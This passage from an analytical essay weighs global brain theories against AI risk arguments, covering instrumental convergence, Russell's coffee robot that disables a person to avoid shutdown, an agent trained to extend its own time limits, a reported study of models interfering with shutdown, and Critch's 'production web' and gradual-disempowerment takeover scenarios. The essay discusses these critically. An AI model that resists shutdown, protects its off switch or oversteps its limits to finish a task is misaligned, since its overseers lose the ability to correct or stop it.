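Heylighen replaces the single goal with many values. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), also at the Global Brain Institute, went further in *Open Ended Intelligence* and denied that intelligence has to start from goals at all. They criticised a widely used definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who measure intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under that definition, the agent, its surroundings and its goal all exist before intelligence begins. But a goal is already a problem to solve, and Weinbaum and Veitas think general intelligence starts earlier, when a system works out what its problems are. They don't think a "universal goal" could solve this, because whatever served some of the goals it contained would harm others.

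They use "open-ended intelligence" to mean a process in which many separate agents gradually coordinate until groups of them form new individuals. In one of their examples, people who speak different languages are brought together and soon talk mostly to those they understand or whose language is similar to their own. As in challenge propagation, useful links grow stronger and the network changes shape, but nobody has to supply a problem to start the process.

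The paper includes a formula for how much of this intelligence there is in a population P at time t:

Intₜ(P) = F(Iₜ(P), OCₜ(P))

I stands for integration, or how closely the members' behaviour is coordinated. OC stands for operational complexity, roughly the number of different things the whole can do. A crowd in which everyone hums a different tune has little integration, and a choir that can sing only one note has little complexity. A choir singing in harmony has a good deal of both. Weinbaum and Veitas leave open how F should combine the two quantities, so the formula shows which quantities matter but can't yet be used to calculate a score.

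In their account, this process produces values. These may conflict at first, just as traders in different parts of a large market may ask very different prices for the same thing. As information spreads, the prices move closer together and eventually settle near a stable level. A network could therefore be intelligent for some time before it valued anything in particular.

That helps the case for a global brain without a central goal, but only while the values remain unsettled. Weinbaum and Veitas write that once a system regulates its values, those values resist change. They define identity as "a set of variables being kept within a certain range", body temperature being one example. A system that keeps returning to such a range effectively has an as-if goal. They reject the view that a system must care about preserving itself from the beginning, but their account readily allows it to start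 doing so later. Nothing in the process ensures that the values it settles on will suit the people involved.

### Goertzel's case against Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of that name, used the idea of open-ended intelligence to argue that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had mistaken a fault of one AI design for a fault of intelligence. They picture an advanced AI as a reward maximiser, which might paralyse everyone's face in a permanent grin if it were rewarded for making people smile. Goertzel regards this as a good objection to giving a machine a simple goal and enormous power, but suggests that an AI that learned complicated human values by interacting with people might be much less literal.

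He admits that a mathematician might find a utility function to fit the behaviour of any finite system, but compares this to the epicycles that astronomers once added to save Ptolemy's model of the heavens. People's goals change constantly and have only a limited influence on what they do. An open-ended intelligence would likewise rewrite its goals as it developed, and might suddenly drop one it had pursued for years.

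Goertzel also questions how common instrumental convergence is. Bostrom wrote that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents would probably pursue the same instrumental values, but didn't make clear whether that meant 90 per cent of them or 0.01 per cent. To Goertzel this sounded like a dog predicting that all future super-dogs will mainly want sex, meat and a run in the fields. People will build an AI, teach it and live with it rather than pick it at random from all possible minds, and he expects this to matter more than what most possible minds would be like.

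Goertzel even doubts that self-preservation would be an advantage. He argues that if AI system A can build any successor, while system B will only build successors that continue its own identity, A has more designs to choose from, so its successors will probably win a contest against B's. This is a clever argument that preserving oneself isn't an advantage, but it doesn't show that pursuing power isn't one, because the winner is whichever system cares only about creating the most powerful successor.

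He writes that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments have "some logical foundation". He tends to agree that superintelligence is possible, that self-improving machines are a likely way to reach it, that people would find its development very hard to predict, and that it would probably abandon its original goals. He partly agrees that its eventual goals would have little in common with human values. But he disagrees that this would probably mean the end of humanity. In his view, Bostrom and Yudkowsky show that a catastrophe is possible and then write as if they had shown that it is likely. He does allow that an AI that learned its values from people could still learn the wrong lessons, or turn against people once it was strong enough.

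After these concessions, the disagreement is mostly about probabilities and which designs people will choose. If the danger comes from reward-maximising systems, much depends on whether developers build them. Heylighen describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people like, as a crucial stage in training today's language models. Goertzel's own project at the time, OpenCog, had explicit, formally stated goals, though he expected them to guide the system only loosely. Weinbaum told him that forcing rigid goals on intelligent agents was a very dangerous path and blamed it on a narrow view of intelligence, but people who hold that view can still build AI systems.

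Goertzel asks what the global brain's goals or utility function would be, and whether these are even the right concepts, but leaves the questions open. He takes some comfort from the fact that its human members are not simple maximisers, and sees no particular reason why they should grow into a system that is. He also reports an argument by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis that a network of people and machines must either hold its machines back or let them do nearly all the thinking. Goertzel replies that humans haven't made ants or bacteria obsolete. That may reassure people about their survival, but not about their influence over the system's goals, since ants have very little influence on what humans want.

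### Self-protection without a survival instinct

LeCun and Zador's article started a public argument with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Russell imagined a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. Someone might switch it off on the way, but it has a button that would disable that person first.

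A robot does not need an evolutionary past to have a reason to avoid being switched off. The calculation is the same as for the paperclip machine. If delivering the coffee is worth 1 point and the person has a 1 per cent chance of switching the robot off first, pressing the button that prevents this raises the expected score from 0.99 points to 1.

LeCun replied that only very foolish designers would leave out safeguards, just as nobody builds a car without brakes. In the example, designers could subtract half a point for pressing the button. The robot would then expect 0.5 points if it pressed the button and 0.99 if it didn't, so it would leave the person alone. But if the robot could also lock the door to keep her away from the switch, the penalty wouldn't apply, and it could again expect 1 point. Russell doubted that designers would get the objective right in advance, and pointed out that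 Facebook, LeCun's employer, had once maximised clicks and later had to stop.

Zador objected that attacking humans would be risky for the robot, since they might retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. This is a fair criticism of stories in which the robot kills everybody. But Russell also wanted to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off, and putting a force field around the switch is still self-protection.

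LeCun's best point was that the robot's interest in staying on would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. This applies to errands but not to jobs without an end, such as keeping a website online or a city supplied with electricity.

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, offered a different reason not to worry about machines that haven't evolved. He imagined a program that solves a sliding-tile puzzle and scores 100 points minus the number of moves. A clever enough program might discover that it can rewrite the scoring rule to give itself an infinite score however the tiles are arranged. It would then have no reason to do anything else. Menezes thought evolved systems wouldn't end up this way because evolution keeps selecting for those that persist.

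But Menezes judges the rewriting by the new rule. Under the old rule, a program that stops with the tiles still jumbled scores less than zero. A program that compares its options by its current rule would therefore leave that rule alone and have a reason to stop anyone else from changing it. Menezes himself expects the usual dangers from machines that are cleverer than humans but not yet clever enough to access their own scoring rule.

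Russell's robot works out its plan in advance, but a system could also learn the same behaviour through training. Suppose developers give an agent thousands of computing jobs and reward it for each one it finishes. Some jobs have a time limit that would normally stop the program, but occasionally the agent happens to extend the limit and completes the job. The reward makes it more likely to extend limits in future. The agent hasn't had to find food or reproduce, and finishing more jobs makes it a more useful tool by that measure.

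Heylighen's own paper contains the basis for this reply. He describes reinforcement learning as a faster form of the trial and error behind evolution, in which successful responses survive and unsuccessful ones die out. He is confident that selecting for usefulness makes AI submissive. But if trainers measure usefulness by finished tasks, whatever protects the agent's means of finishing them will also tend to survive. When a reader sent Boudry a study in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism, he replied on Human Progress that they were trying to complete the task and had no stable drive to stay alive. That may well be right, but Russell's example would also lead us to expect an agent to resist shutdown in order to complete its task.

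None of this establishes that such systems would go on to seek power over humanity. Boudry calls the argument from instrumental convergence weak and speculative, though in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) he describes its assumptions only as contested. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad examines the argument's leading defences in detail and concludes that none of them supports a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower people. A robot might guard its off switch until it finishes an errand without ever trying to take over the world. But the coffee example does refute the inference that a machine has no reason to protect itself if it never evolved.

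Heylighen says that chatbots lack drives because they don't produce their own components. But in 2007 he described global society as a system that does produce its own components. If he was right, the global brain would meet the condition under which he expects drives to arise.

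## The view of some global brain researchers that social systems pursue their own survival

Some of Heylighen's colleagues think such drives have existed for a long time. In their view, bureaucracies, markets and states already act to preserve themselves, and the global brain will contain these social systems from the start.

Lenartowicz (2017), in *Creatures of the semiosphere*, argued that people may not be the only ones selecting the technologies that go into the global brain. In her view, social systems, which began to emerge as early as the Neolithic, can become autonomous intelligent agents and may be the most advanced intelligence now operating on Earth. If so, they put their own selective pressure on the global brain. This challenges the school's usual reason for optimism, which is that people were here before the global brain and so can select its technologies. They will tend to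 choose those that improve their lives, and the result should be a superintelligence with humans as its main beneficiaries.

Suppose the doctors and patients at a clinic all prefer software that leaves them more time to talk. Insurers pay only for treatments with a code, so the clinic buys software that produces codes. This software can spread to every clinic in the country even if nobody involved likes it.

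This also weakens the comparison between AI development and domestication. An ox is docile towards the people who breed it, but if an organisation's routines partly determine which AI systems are selected, a perfectly obedient system could still serve those routines better than it serves people.

### Luhmann's social systems

Lenartowicz takes her idea of a social system from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. For Luhmann, a court consists of communications rather than judges, clerks and a building. A claim leads to a defence, the defence leads to a judgment, and the judgment may lead to an appeal or serve as a precedent in later cases. The court continues after its judges retire, as long as each communication leads to another. It can't exist without people, but Luhmann treats them as part of its surroundings.

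Luhmann could therefore call social systems autopoietic. Their components are communications, and communications produce further communications.

One difficulty is that a court has no physical boundary like an animal's skin. Lenartowicz noted in *Niklas Luhmann's Social Systems* that social systems seem to lack the clear boundaries that would let them exist as independent beings, which is one reason people don't usually think of them as the next step in evolution after humans. Luhmann's theory supplies a different kind of boundary, in which the court itself determines which communications are part of its proceedings. If a judge tells her husband over breakfast that the defendant is guilty, her remark doesn't count, but it does if she says it in court an hour later.

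### How a pattern of communications comes to govern

In 2018 Heylighen and several co-authors described how such systems could come to control the people who keep them going. They counted every decision that has an effect as part of governance, wherever somebody makes it. On this definition, the people who negotiate climate treaties govern carbon emissions only to a small extent, and countless local decisions about investment and consumption matter more. This might suggest that humanity governs itself collectively. Heylighen and his co-authors concluded instead that social systems govern themselves, in roughly four steps:

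1. Somebody expresses something in words or other symbols, and somebody else interprets it. This is a communication.
2. The communication changes something, and people notice the change and attribute it to the communication. This makes it a decision.
3. People recognise the decision as continuing earlier ones, so that together they form a chain.
4. People come to expect the chain to continue and choose mainly among actions that fit it. The recurring pattern now has more influence on what happens than most individual choices.

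An email that approves a budget is a communication only if somebody reads it, and a decision only if something changes as a result. If the department spends the money and an accountant records that the email authorised the spending, the email joins a chain that includes last year's budget, and next year's manager will probably start from the same figures.

The researchers acknowledge that this account is circular. A social system exists only because people perceive it as having effects, and it has those effects only because they perceive it as existing. Money works the same way, since a banknote buys bread only while the baker expects others to accept it. Even a very powerful social system can therefore collapse quickly if people stop believing in it.

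### The office manager

The authors illustrate the effect on individuals with three imaginary people. One of them, Y, is a middle manager of nearly fifty who has spent the last sixteen years in the same office. The work bores him, the room has no windows, and he eats too much because food is one of his few remaining pleasures. He dreams of founding a start-up, but he has a mortgage, a parent in a wheelchair and two children who will soon finish school, one of whom wants to study abroad. Y handles important matters at work and could make a difference there, but he no longer cares to and just does what others expect.

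The authors call the story that connects Y to his place in society, in which he is a responsible, hard-working breadwinner, "personware." They regard this story as a small social system inside his mind. Y needs an income to live, and he earns it by being a reliable employee, so he comes to treat any threat to that role as a threat to his survival. Whatever doesn't fit the role goes into his fantasies.

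They use the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's idea of the double bind to explain why Y doesn't see this happening. People discourage Y from showing boredom or desperation, but they also tell him that such feelings are nothing to be ashamed of and that everyone will understand. In effect, they deny that anybody discourages him. He can't resolve the contradiction, so he makes up a story that hides it. He defends staying in the job as his own rational choice and advises others to do the same.

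Nobody at Y's company has to plan any of this. If a social system leads people to confuse the survival of their role with their own survival, they will work to maintain the system, and it will tend to outlast systems that don't have this effect. These researchers call this an evolutionary advantage, and argue that social systems can lead people to sacrifice their energy, happiness and even their own lives and those of their loved ones to keep the system going, as in war.

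They then use the argument against Bostrom. They write that his scenarios become familiar if readers replace the future AI with past and present social systems. A bureaucracy, too, can pick one result, use everything else to keep producing it, and end up with something nobody intended. On this view, people who fear an AI takeover have overlooked that humans were never in charge.

These researchers credit social systems with great progress against hunger and disease, and they don't want to abolish them. They want to guarantee everyone a livelihood whatever role they play, so that Y could leave his job without risking his family's home. A basic income paid by a state wouldn't be enough, because people would then depend on their role as citizens. Any project that brings about this change must also devote no resources to perpetuating itself, and must dissolve once its work is done. This condition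 makes sense only if the researchers expect a new social system to start preserving itself unless its designers prevent it.

### The inconsistency over autopoiesis

Heylighen thus argued in 2018 that systems without a leader can act to preserve themselves. Two of his other papers lead to the same conclusion in fewer steps. In the 2026 paper, he holds that living things have a drive to survive because they produce themselves, and in the 2007 paper on the superorganism, he held that global society also produces itself. If both claims are right, the global brain is the nervous system of something with a drive to survive.

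In 2007 Heylighen wrote that an organism's particular goals all serve an overall goal, the survival and reproduction of its organisation, and he applied this model to society, which he treated as a superorganism. He argued that the superorganism's networks will tend to spread to the most remote places, because it is in the superorganism's interest to suppress disturbances at its edges as well as at its core. He suggested that wars, famines and epidemics persist in regions such as Central Africa because these networks haven't properly reached them. He could even imagine global society having offspring, in the form of colonies on other planets.

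People in remote regions might be very glad to have the hospitals and telephone lines. But Bostrom and Omohundro expect that a machine that makes paperclips would also expand to remove threats.

Heylighen's account leaves open the possibility that a global society has no drive to survive. According to the 2026 paper, a system that produces itself has such a drive only if natural selection has also shaped it, which is why a flame needs a constant supply of energy but doesn't strive for it. There is only one global society, so it can't have been selected over competing global societies. It might therefore produce its own components without any urge to continue.

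Heylighen and Beigi make it harder to maintain that a distributed global brain would lack a drive to survive. They define an "organization" as a network of processes that is closed (it produces no new kinds of things) and self-maintaining (it eventually produces again whatever it uses up). Their example is a simplified ecosystem. Plants take in carbon dioxide and minerals and give off oxygen. Animals eat plants, breathe the oxygen and leave carbon dioxide and waste. Bacteria turn the waste back into minerals and carbon dioxide, so everything used up is replaced and no new kinds of things appear. Heylighen and Beigi argue that networks of this sort eventually settle into such a state on their own, and that survival and growth are therefore the system's "implicit goal". Their argument doesn't rely on natural selection, and they also apply the theory to markets and social systems.

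An implicit goal in this sense can be very modest. Heylighen and Beigi use the same method to say that a ball on a hillside desires to be at the bottom. If a drought kills half the plants in their ecosystem, the rest can grow back, but if it kills all of them, nothing in the system will search for more the way a thirsty animal searches for water. The theory therefore attributes an as-if goal to global society, but not yet a drive.

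Global society contains people who search for what it lacks. When a metal runs short, geologists look for new deposits and engineers for substitutes. This makes society much more like the thirsty animal than the ecosystem. Heylighen could still answer that the drive belongs to the geologists, who have evolved, and that society merely benefits from it.

Heylighen and Lenartowicz also disagree about which systems produce themselves. In 2007 Heylighen held that only global society fully produces itself, because every country, company and family gets people, goods or knowledge from outside. In Luhmann's theory, people aren't components of a company, so a company that hires from outside can still be autopoietic, or self-producing. A drive to survive would belong to the network as a whole if Heylighen is right, but could belong to thousands of systems within it if Lenartowicz is right, and those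 systems may need quite different things to survive.

### A global immune system

An organism also has to defend itself, and in his 2007 paper Heylighen describes society as having an immune system, made up mainly of the police, the courts and the army. The body's immune system attacks bacteria and any of the body's own cells that stop obeying the rules, as cancer cells do. Society similarly defends itself against outside threats, such as foreign enemies and infectious diseases, and against what Heylighen calls "internal renegades", such as criminals, terrorists and computer viruses. He predicted that the computer network would acquire an immune system modelled on white blood cells. He has proposed a "global immune system" to limit the dangers he expects on the way to a benevolent global brain.

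Such a system would clearly help the whole network preserve itself. It would detect departures from normal operation and correct them, and it would protect the network's organisation even against some of its own members. Most people want protection from epidemics and malware, so this isn't sinister in itself. But members may not want what counts as normal operation. Striking workers and whistleblowers also disrupt it, and unlike cancer cells, they have wishes that need to be taken into account.

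Suppose the people of one continent decide that the global brain is harming their children and start to disconnect its data centres. In 2000, Heylighen reassured readers of his FAQ that the network would cease to exist if people stopped using it. But if the global brain's immune system treated the disconnection as an attack and rerouted power to keep the data centres running, it would be preventing a shutdown, as Russell's coffee robot does when it disables the person at the off switch.

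In his 2007 paper, Heylighen is more relaxed about people who want to leave. The superorganism could tolerate hermits, communes and isolated monasteries that ignored its rules, provided they didn't endanger anyone inside. He expected few people to choose this, since they would have to give up comfort, company and medical care. A country that left would fall behind the others until its government changed course. None of this requires force, but somebody has to judge who endangers those inside, and the paper doesn't explain who would do this or how an outsider could appeal.

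### Influence without force

A network could also keep going by influencing what people want, so that nobody tried to leave. Goertzel raised a version of this worry in his 2011 interview with Heylighen on the IEET site. He accepted that people's surroundings influence them without their noticing, but thought those surroundings were fairly chaotic. He suspected that a mature global brain would influence people more coherently and intentionally. They might feel just as free, because people are good at inventing stories about their own freedom, but in some sense they would be less free.

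Heylighen answered that people's surroundings are much less chaotic than they seem. Members of a culture drive on the same side of the road, shake hands, eat with forks and get nearly all their beliefs from one another, and they rarely question this. He concluded that culture is already a kind of global brain, though a slow one. He granted that a faster one might leave people less time to question its suggestions, but he argued that the suggestions would be explicit, so people could more easily remember that the ideas came from outside, examine the reasons for them and reject them. He had been questioning assumptions since he was 14 and had little fear of becoming the global brain's slave.

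Goertzel pointed out that both of them had grown up before the network became so prominent. A society dominated by it might produce fewer people like them. Such a society might offer more freedom to the few who wanted it while leading nearly everyone else not to want it. He wasn't sure of this, because the internet had also helped eccentrics find one another, such as speakers of Lojban, an artificial language based on formal logic.

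He also noted that Google doesn't explain how it ranks its results, since this would give away its formulas. Heylighen agreed that commercial secrecy was a major obstacle and made manipulation hard to detect. This is a large concession, because he had used Google to illustrate how the global brain would leave people free to choose, and people can't examine the reasons for a suggestion if a company keeps them secret.

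Heylighen's remark about culture is also less comforting than he intended. In 2011 he argued that the global brain would be nothing new because culture already shapes almost everything people think. In 2018 he and his co-authors described much the same fact as a loss of control from which humanity needed to free itself.

### Whether social systems are agents or descriptions

Social systems may not want anything, and talk of their survival may only be a way of describing what people do. Heylighen often writes in this spirit. In the 2007 paper he was less interested in whether society is strictly a superorganism than in whether it is useful to model it as one, and he admitted that a weaker theory could probably explain most of the trends he discussed. Heylighen and Beigi adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating something as having beliefs and desires when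 this helps to predict what it will do. *Social systems*, which also builds on Luhmann, argues instead that social organisations are "concrete, non-metaphorical, cognitive agents".

Y doesn't help to decide between these views, because a man with a mortgage and two children to support would hesitate to resign even if his company had no tendency to preserve itself. The paper's third imaginary person, Z, is a better test. She is a university researcher who wants to work on urgent global problems but has to think about her publications first. It seems to her that everyone around her is also chasing their own organisation's rewards, and that nobody can do anything new as a result. The pattern continues even though the people in it may not want it.

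Ordinary incentives can also explain this. As long as hiring committees count publications, each researcher needs them, whatever she thinks of the system. But describing the pattern as something that maintains itself adds the prediction that replacing all the researchers would change very little, which we couldn't infer just from knowing what the present researchers want.

Nobody has shown how strong such tendencies are in general. Lenartowicz combined several existing theories to make her case, and the 2018 account relies on fictional people. These arguments make it plausible that social systems can preserve themselves at people's expense, but we can't tell from them how often this happens or how hard it is to stop.

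The descriptive reading also creates a problem for Heylighen. If global society's drive to survive is only a figure of speech, then so is the benevolence he expects of the global brain, because he can't take the reassuring descriptions literally and treat the worrying ones as metaphors.

### Dependence on people

A stronger reply is that the superorganism would act to survive but would not harm anyone by doing so, because it consists of people, and an organism that poisons its own cells soon dies.

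Heylighen adds an argument from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety holds that a controller's responses must be at least as varied as what it has to control. If ten kinds of disturbance each need a different response and the controller has only four responses, six kinds will go uncorrected. No central authority has as much variety as a whole society. Soviet planners, for example, couldn't work out how many shoes people needed. The superorganism therefore has the best chance of survival if its members make their own decisions and develop in different directions. Even an ant colony finds food more efficiently if some ants regularly leave the established trail.

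This is a good argument against a global dictatorship, but it supports only the freedom that helps the whole survive. A colony benefits when an ant wanders off and finds food, but not when an ant persuades the others to abandon the nest. Heylighen and his co-authors similarly suggested in 2018 that social systems have evolved to give people enough freedom to be useful and a mostly illusory sense of independence. A system's dependence on people in general also does little to protect any particular person, just as farmers depend on their cows but still send individual cows to slaughter.

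Social systems' dependence on people may not last, either. According to the 2018 paper, they need people because human minds produce and interpret their communications, and AI is a potentially more reliable and less whimsical competitor for this job. A chatbot can already draft a legal claim, write the defence and summarise the judgment. The more an organisation can run on messages between machines, the less people can hinder it by refusing to cooperate. The paper's authors hope that AI will take over the routine work that social systems now demand of people and protect people from those systems, but they present this as an opportunity that people have to seize.

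### Survival without domination

Even a system that no longer needed people might have no reason to dominate them. A human body keeps its temperature at around 36.5 degrees without controlling other bodies. In Heylighen and Beigi's example of an ecosystem, plants, animals and bacteria sustain one another, and the ecosystem as a whole doesn't conquer anything. Heylighen argued in 2026 that the desire for dominance arose because organisms had to compete for scarce resources. A single global society would have no other society to compete with.

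In 2007 he gave several reasons to expect only one. Countries that cut themselves off lose access to new products and knowledge. If two large blocs form, as in the Cold War, small differences in their rates of progress grow until the weaker bloc has to open up. Global communication also leads people to adopt the same standards, and he thought the basic values of different cultures were largely the same already.

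Ronfeldt disagrees in *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?* and thinks separate, competing superorganisms have become more likely. Each would then have rivals to defend itself against and win resources from. Heylighen expects a desire for dominance to evolve under these conditions. Even a single global society would still contain competing companies and states.

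## The argument that competition gives leaderless systems goals

Some AI safety researchers argue that competition among companies and states is enough to make a whole society pursue resources. They think selection can have the same effect as a utility function. If people keep copying, funding or linking to whatever gains the most resources, the system drifts towards gaining resources, even though nobody chose that goal.

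Imagine 100 companies of equal size. Ninety-nine of them pay most of their profits to their owners and grow by 2 per cent a year. The last one reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent. After 61 years it is bigger than the other 99 put together, and after a century it makes up 95 per cent of the economy. Almost all business now serves expansion, although no company changed its policy. If a court cut that company back to its original share, it would outgrow the others combined again over the next 61 years. Expansion is therefore an as-if goal of this economy.

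Selection here takes place among the parts of global society, so the argument avoids the objection that global society has no drive to survive because it never competed with other global societies. The companies only have to differ, keep their policies and grow at different rates as a result. Real companies run out of customers and change their policies, so the actual figures would be quite different. The largest company also still has owners, who could decide to stop expanding and spend the money on hospitals. Much of the disagreement is about whether people would keep the ability to make such decisions.

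### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic" if it tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry it out. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people may lead at different times, and the group still arrives. It might be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to stop just one person.

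The walkers all want to eat there, so this group has a goal in the ordinary sense. Critch's main story, the "production web", does without a shared intention:

1. Technology companies sell AI assistants that recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can do almost their entire job.
2. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, which puts pressure on all the others to automate.
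3. The most automated companies make deals faster and trade increasingly with one another. Together they can supply their own materials, buildings, electricity and robots.
4. They replace nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies are harming anyone.
5. Banks run by people are too slow for these companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the records they would need to understand what is going on.
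6. People eventually realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut down their well-defended facilities. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then retells the story with different participants but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, some banks automate and keep their customers, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract more of these companies and boom, so the stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind.

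Replacing one participant changes little. If a single board refuses to automate, its company takes longer to agree deals and charges more, so its customers go to a rival. The company shrinks, and the rival does what the company would have done if it had automated. Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps removing slower methods of production, including people. He doesn't recommend thinking of the loop as an agent, and he says some processes of this kind are good. For example, he supports a proposal to have regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI risks.

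Critch made up the story, so we can't judge how likely its ending is from three versions that end the same way. The story is more useful as a warning that making one company's AI safe won't help much if a less careful company can take its place. Critch therefore wants both to reduce competitive pressure and to build AI systems that strongly prefer not to push people aside.

Competition explains why the companies in the story produce so much, but not why their owners stop getting the benefit. An AI manager that did what the shareholders wanted could expand as fast as any other and still pay them whenever they asked. Critch says the companies' real objectives are opaque sets of parameters tuned during the early software boom, which suggests that something went wrong inside the individual companies too.

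Competition may weaken supervision. If one board takes a week to review each large decision while its rival's software decides in an hour, the board has a reason to review fewer decisions. It might do so even if it would prefer every board to take a week. A law that imposed the same delay on every company would solve this problem if companies couldn't escape it by moving abroad.

### When institutions stop needing people

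A government that still depended on its citizens would have a strong reason to pass such a law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken this reason. People influence the economy, culture and the state deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but these systems also serve people because they need people to function. According to the paper, it is easy to underestimate how much this dependence matters because it has always existed.

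You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn money, and you have money because somebody pays you to work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages, and businesses would have less reason to make what those people want.

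Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave many governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their people, and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without asking much of ordinary taxpayers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If AI also ran its surveillance and weapons, the government would need fewer soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order.

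Culture has also depended on people. Beliefs that ruin the communities that hold them usually disappear with those communities, which limits how harmful beliefs can become. If AI systems wrote and spread most ideas, beliefs that were disastrous for people could survive without human believers.

These systems may fail to keep one another in check, even if no AI system plots against anyone. The state could, for example, tax AI companies and give the money to people who have lost their jobs. That would protect their incomes, but they would then depend on a state that no longer needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The economy can also influence the state, as when the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes.

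They distinguish two outcomes. People might live comfortably but have little say in what happens, or they might be unable to afford food and housing because automated industries outbid them for land and energy. The authors think the second could lead to human extinction.

People might lose influence over a global brain even while remaining part of it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in real life, describes how people could lose influence without losing their jobs. According to the study, teams of people and AI might produce work that expresses different values from the work people would do without AI. If those teams were also more efficient, they could outcompete everyone else, and a growing share of important work would depart from human values.

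A model by Aydin Mohseni shows more exactly how far being needed protects people. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, considers an AI that doesn't care about people at all. Let θ stand for the fraction of its full output that it could produce without them. If people can't make it pay for a breakdown in cooperation, the largest share of resources it would be willing to leave them is:

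1 − θ

Suppose people need 20 per cent of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, and that this share is also enough to keep them working. An AI that could produce 70 per cent of its output alone would be willing to leave them up to 30 per cent, so a deal is possible. People might still get less than they need if the AI could negotiate a smaller share for them. If the AI learned to produce 90 per cent alone, it would leave them at most 10 per cent. In this model, making the AI more powerful doesn't change the result unless it also makes the AI less dependent on people.

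### Schneider's megasystem problem

Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, argues in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024) that a global brain would lead to a problem of control. Her argument has three main premises. The first is that AI systems become far better than people at some or all tasks. The second is that one or more of these systems spread across the internet and join with the leading apps and search engines. The third is that people constantly exchange information with these systems and so become parts of a global brain.

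Schneider uses "global brain" more narrowly than Heylighen. In her sense, a single company's services could form one, and there could be several. People could take part without brain implants. Users who scroll through a social media feed already give the system data on what holds their attention, which it uses to select what to show them next.

Schneider calls a global brain "leashed in" if an organisation controls it, and autonomous if it forms and pursues goals of its own. Google's email, maps, search and documents are closer to the first kind, since Google decides what they are for. She thinks that aiming for profit tends to produce instrumental goals, such as discouraging competitors and making it hard for users to leave. If everyone in your office edits documents in Google Docs, you have to use it too. But Google's managers may have intended that, so the example doesn't show that a system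 without managers would develop the same goals.

Schneider's "AI megasystem control problem" concerns what happens when services from different companies interact. Microsoft could correct its Bing chatbot after an early version behaved erratically, but no company or government has authority over all the chatbots, search engines and apps that might affect one another. Methods that make one company's system safe may not work with another's. Schneider says studying a single chatbot is like trying to explain how a flock moves by studying one bird.

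It may also be hard to tell what belongs to such a system. Several networks can use the same app for different purposes, and some of their members may be hidden. Schneider calls this the network identification problem. This problem weakens Heylighen's assurance that people could simply stop using the network, because they can't do so if they don't know which of their apps belong to it.

These are good reasons to think a megasystem could surprise its makers, but they don't show that it would seek power. Schneider relies partly on a simulated game of hide-and-seek and unexpected behaviour by single chatbots, and she finds it hard to tell whether a global brain in her sense already exists.

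### General intelligence without a general agent

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) have since made a similar case in *Distributional AGI Safety*, with more detail about how the parts would work together. They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear in a group of AI agents, none of which has it alone, and call this "patchwork AGI".

In their example, four agents produce a financial report. The first divides up the work and asks the second to find market news and company filings. The third extracts the figures, and the fourth writes and runs code to look for trends. The first then combines the results. The agents work much like John, Ann and their colleagues in Heylighen's office.

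The authors also give an economic reason to expect such networks. The most powerful model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses have an incentive to send each task to a cheaper, suitable specialist. The authors think people might join these networks too. If the network set the objectives and gave people only narrow tasks, such as physical work, they would still count it as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

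This supports a version of the global brain school's first premise, that very high intelligence will arise in a network. But Tomašev and colleagues see it as a reason for more safety work. The network could become generally intelligent without anyone noticing, because every agent in it could fail a test that the group would pass. They also argue that agents could form groups whose aims differ from their members' aims, as people do in companies. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which takes up their hypothesis, notes that checking each agent therefore doesn't ensure that the whole system is safe.

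### Challenge propagation when clicks count as benefit

In Heylighen's model of challenge propagation, the benefit that strengthens a link depends on the receiver's own needs. A company that runs a real network can easily count clicks and revenue, but it can't observe those needs directly.

Suppose a platform sends people with back pain either to an exercise programme or to alarming videos about spinal disease. The exercises often work, and then people stop looking for help. The videos rarely help, but they get people to watch another one. Under the learning rule used earlier for Ana's apples, each link's strength settles around the fraction of its uses that count as successes. The invented figures below show how much the strengths depend on what counts as a success.

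| | Exercises | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of relieving the pain | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of getting another click | 30% | 70% |
| Share of requests if relief strengthens links | 80% | 20% |
| Share of requests if clicks strengthen links | 30% | 70% |

When relief strengthens the links, 68 per cent of requests end in relief, compared with only 38 per cent when clicks strengthen them. The agents and the learning rule are the same in both cases, and the lower rate doesn't require anyone to want people to stay in pain.

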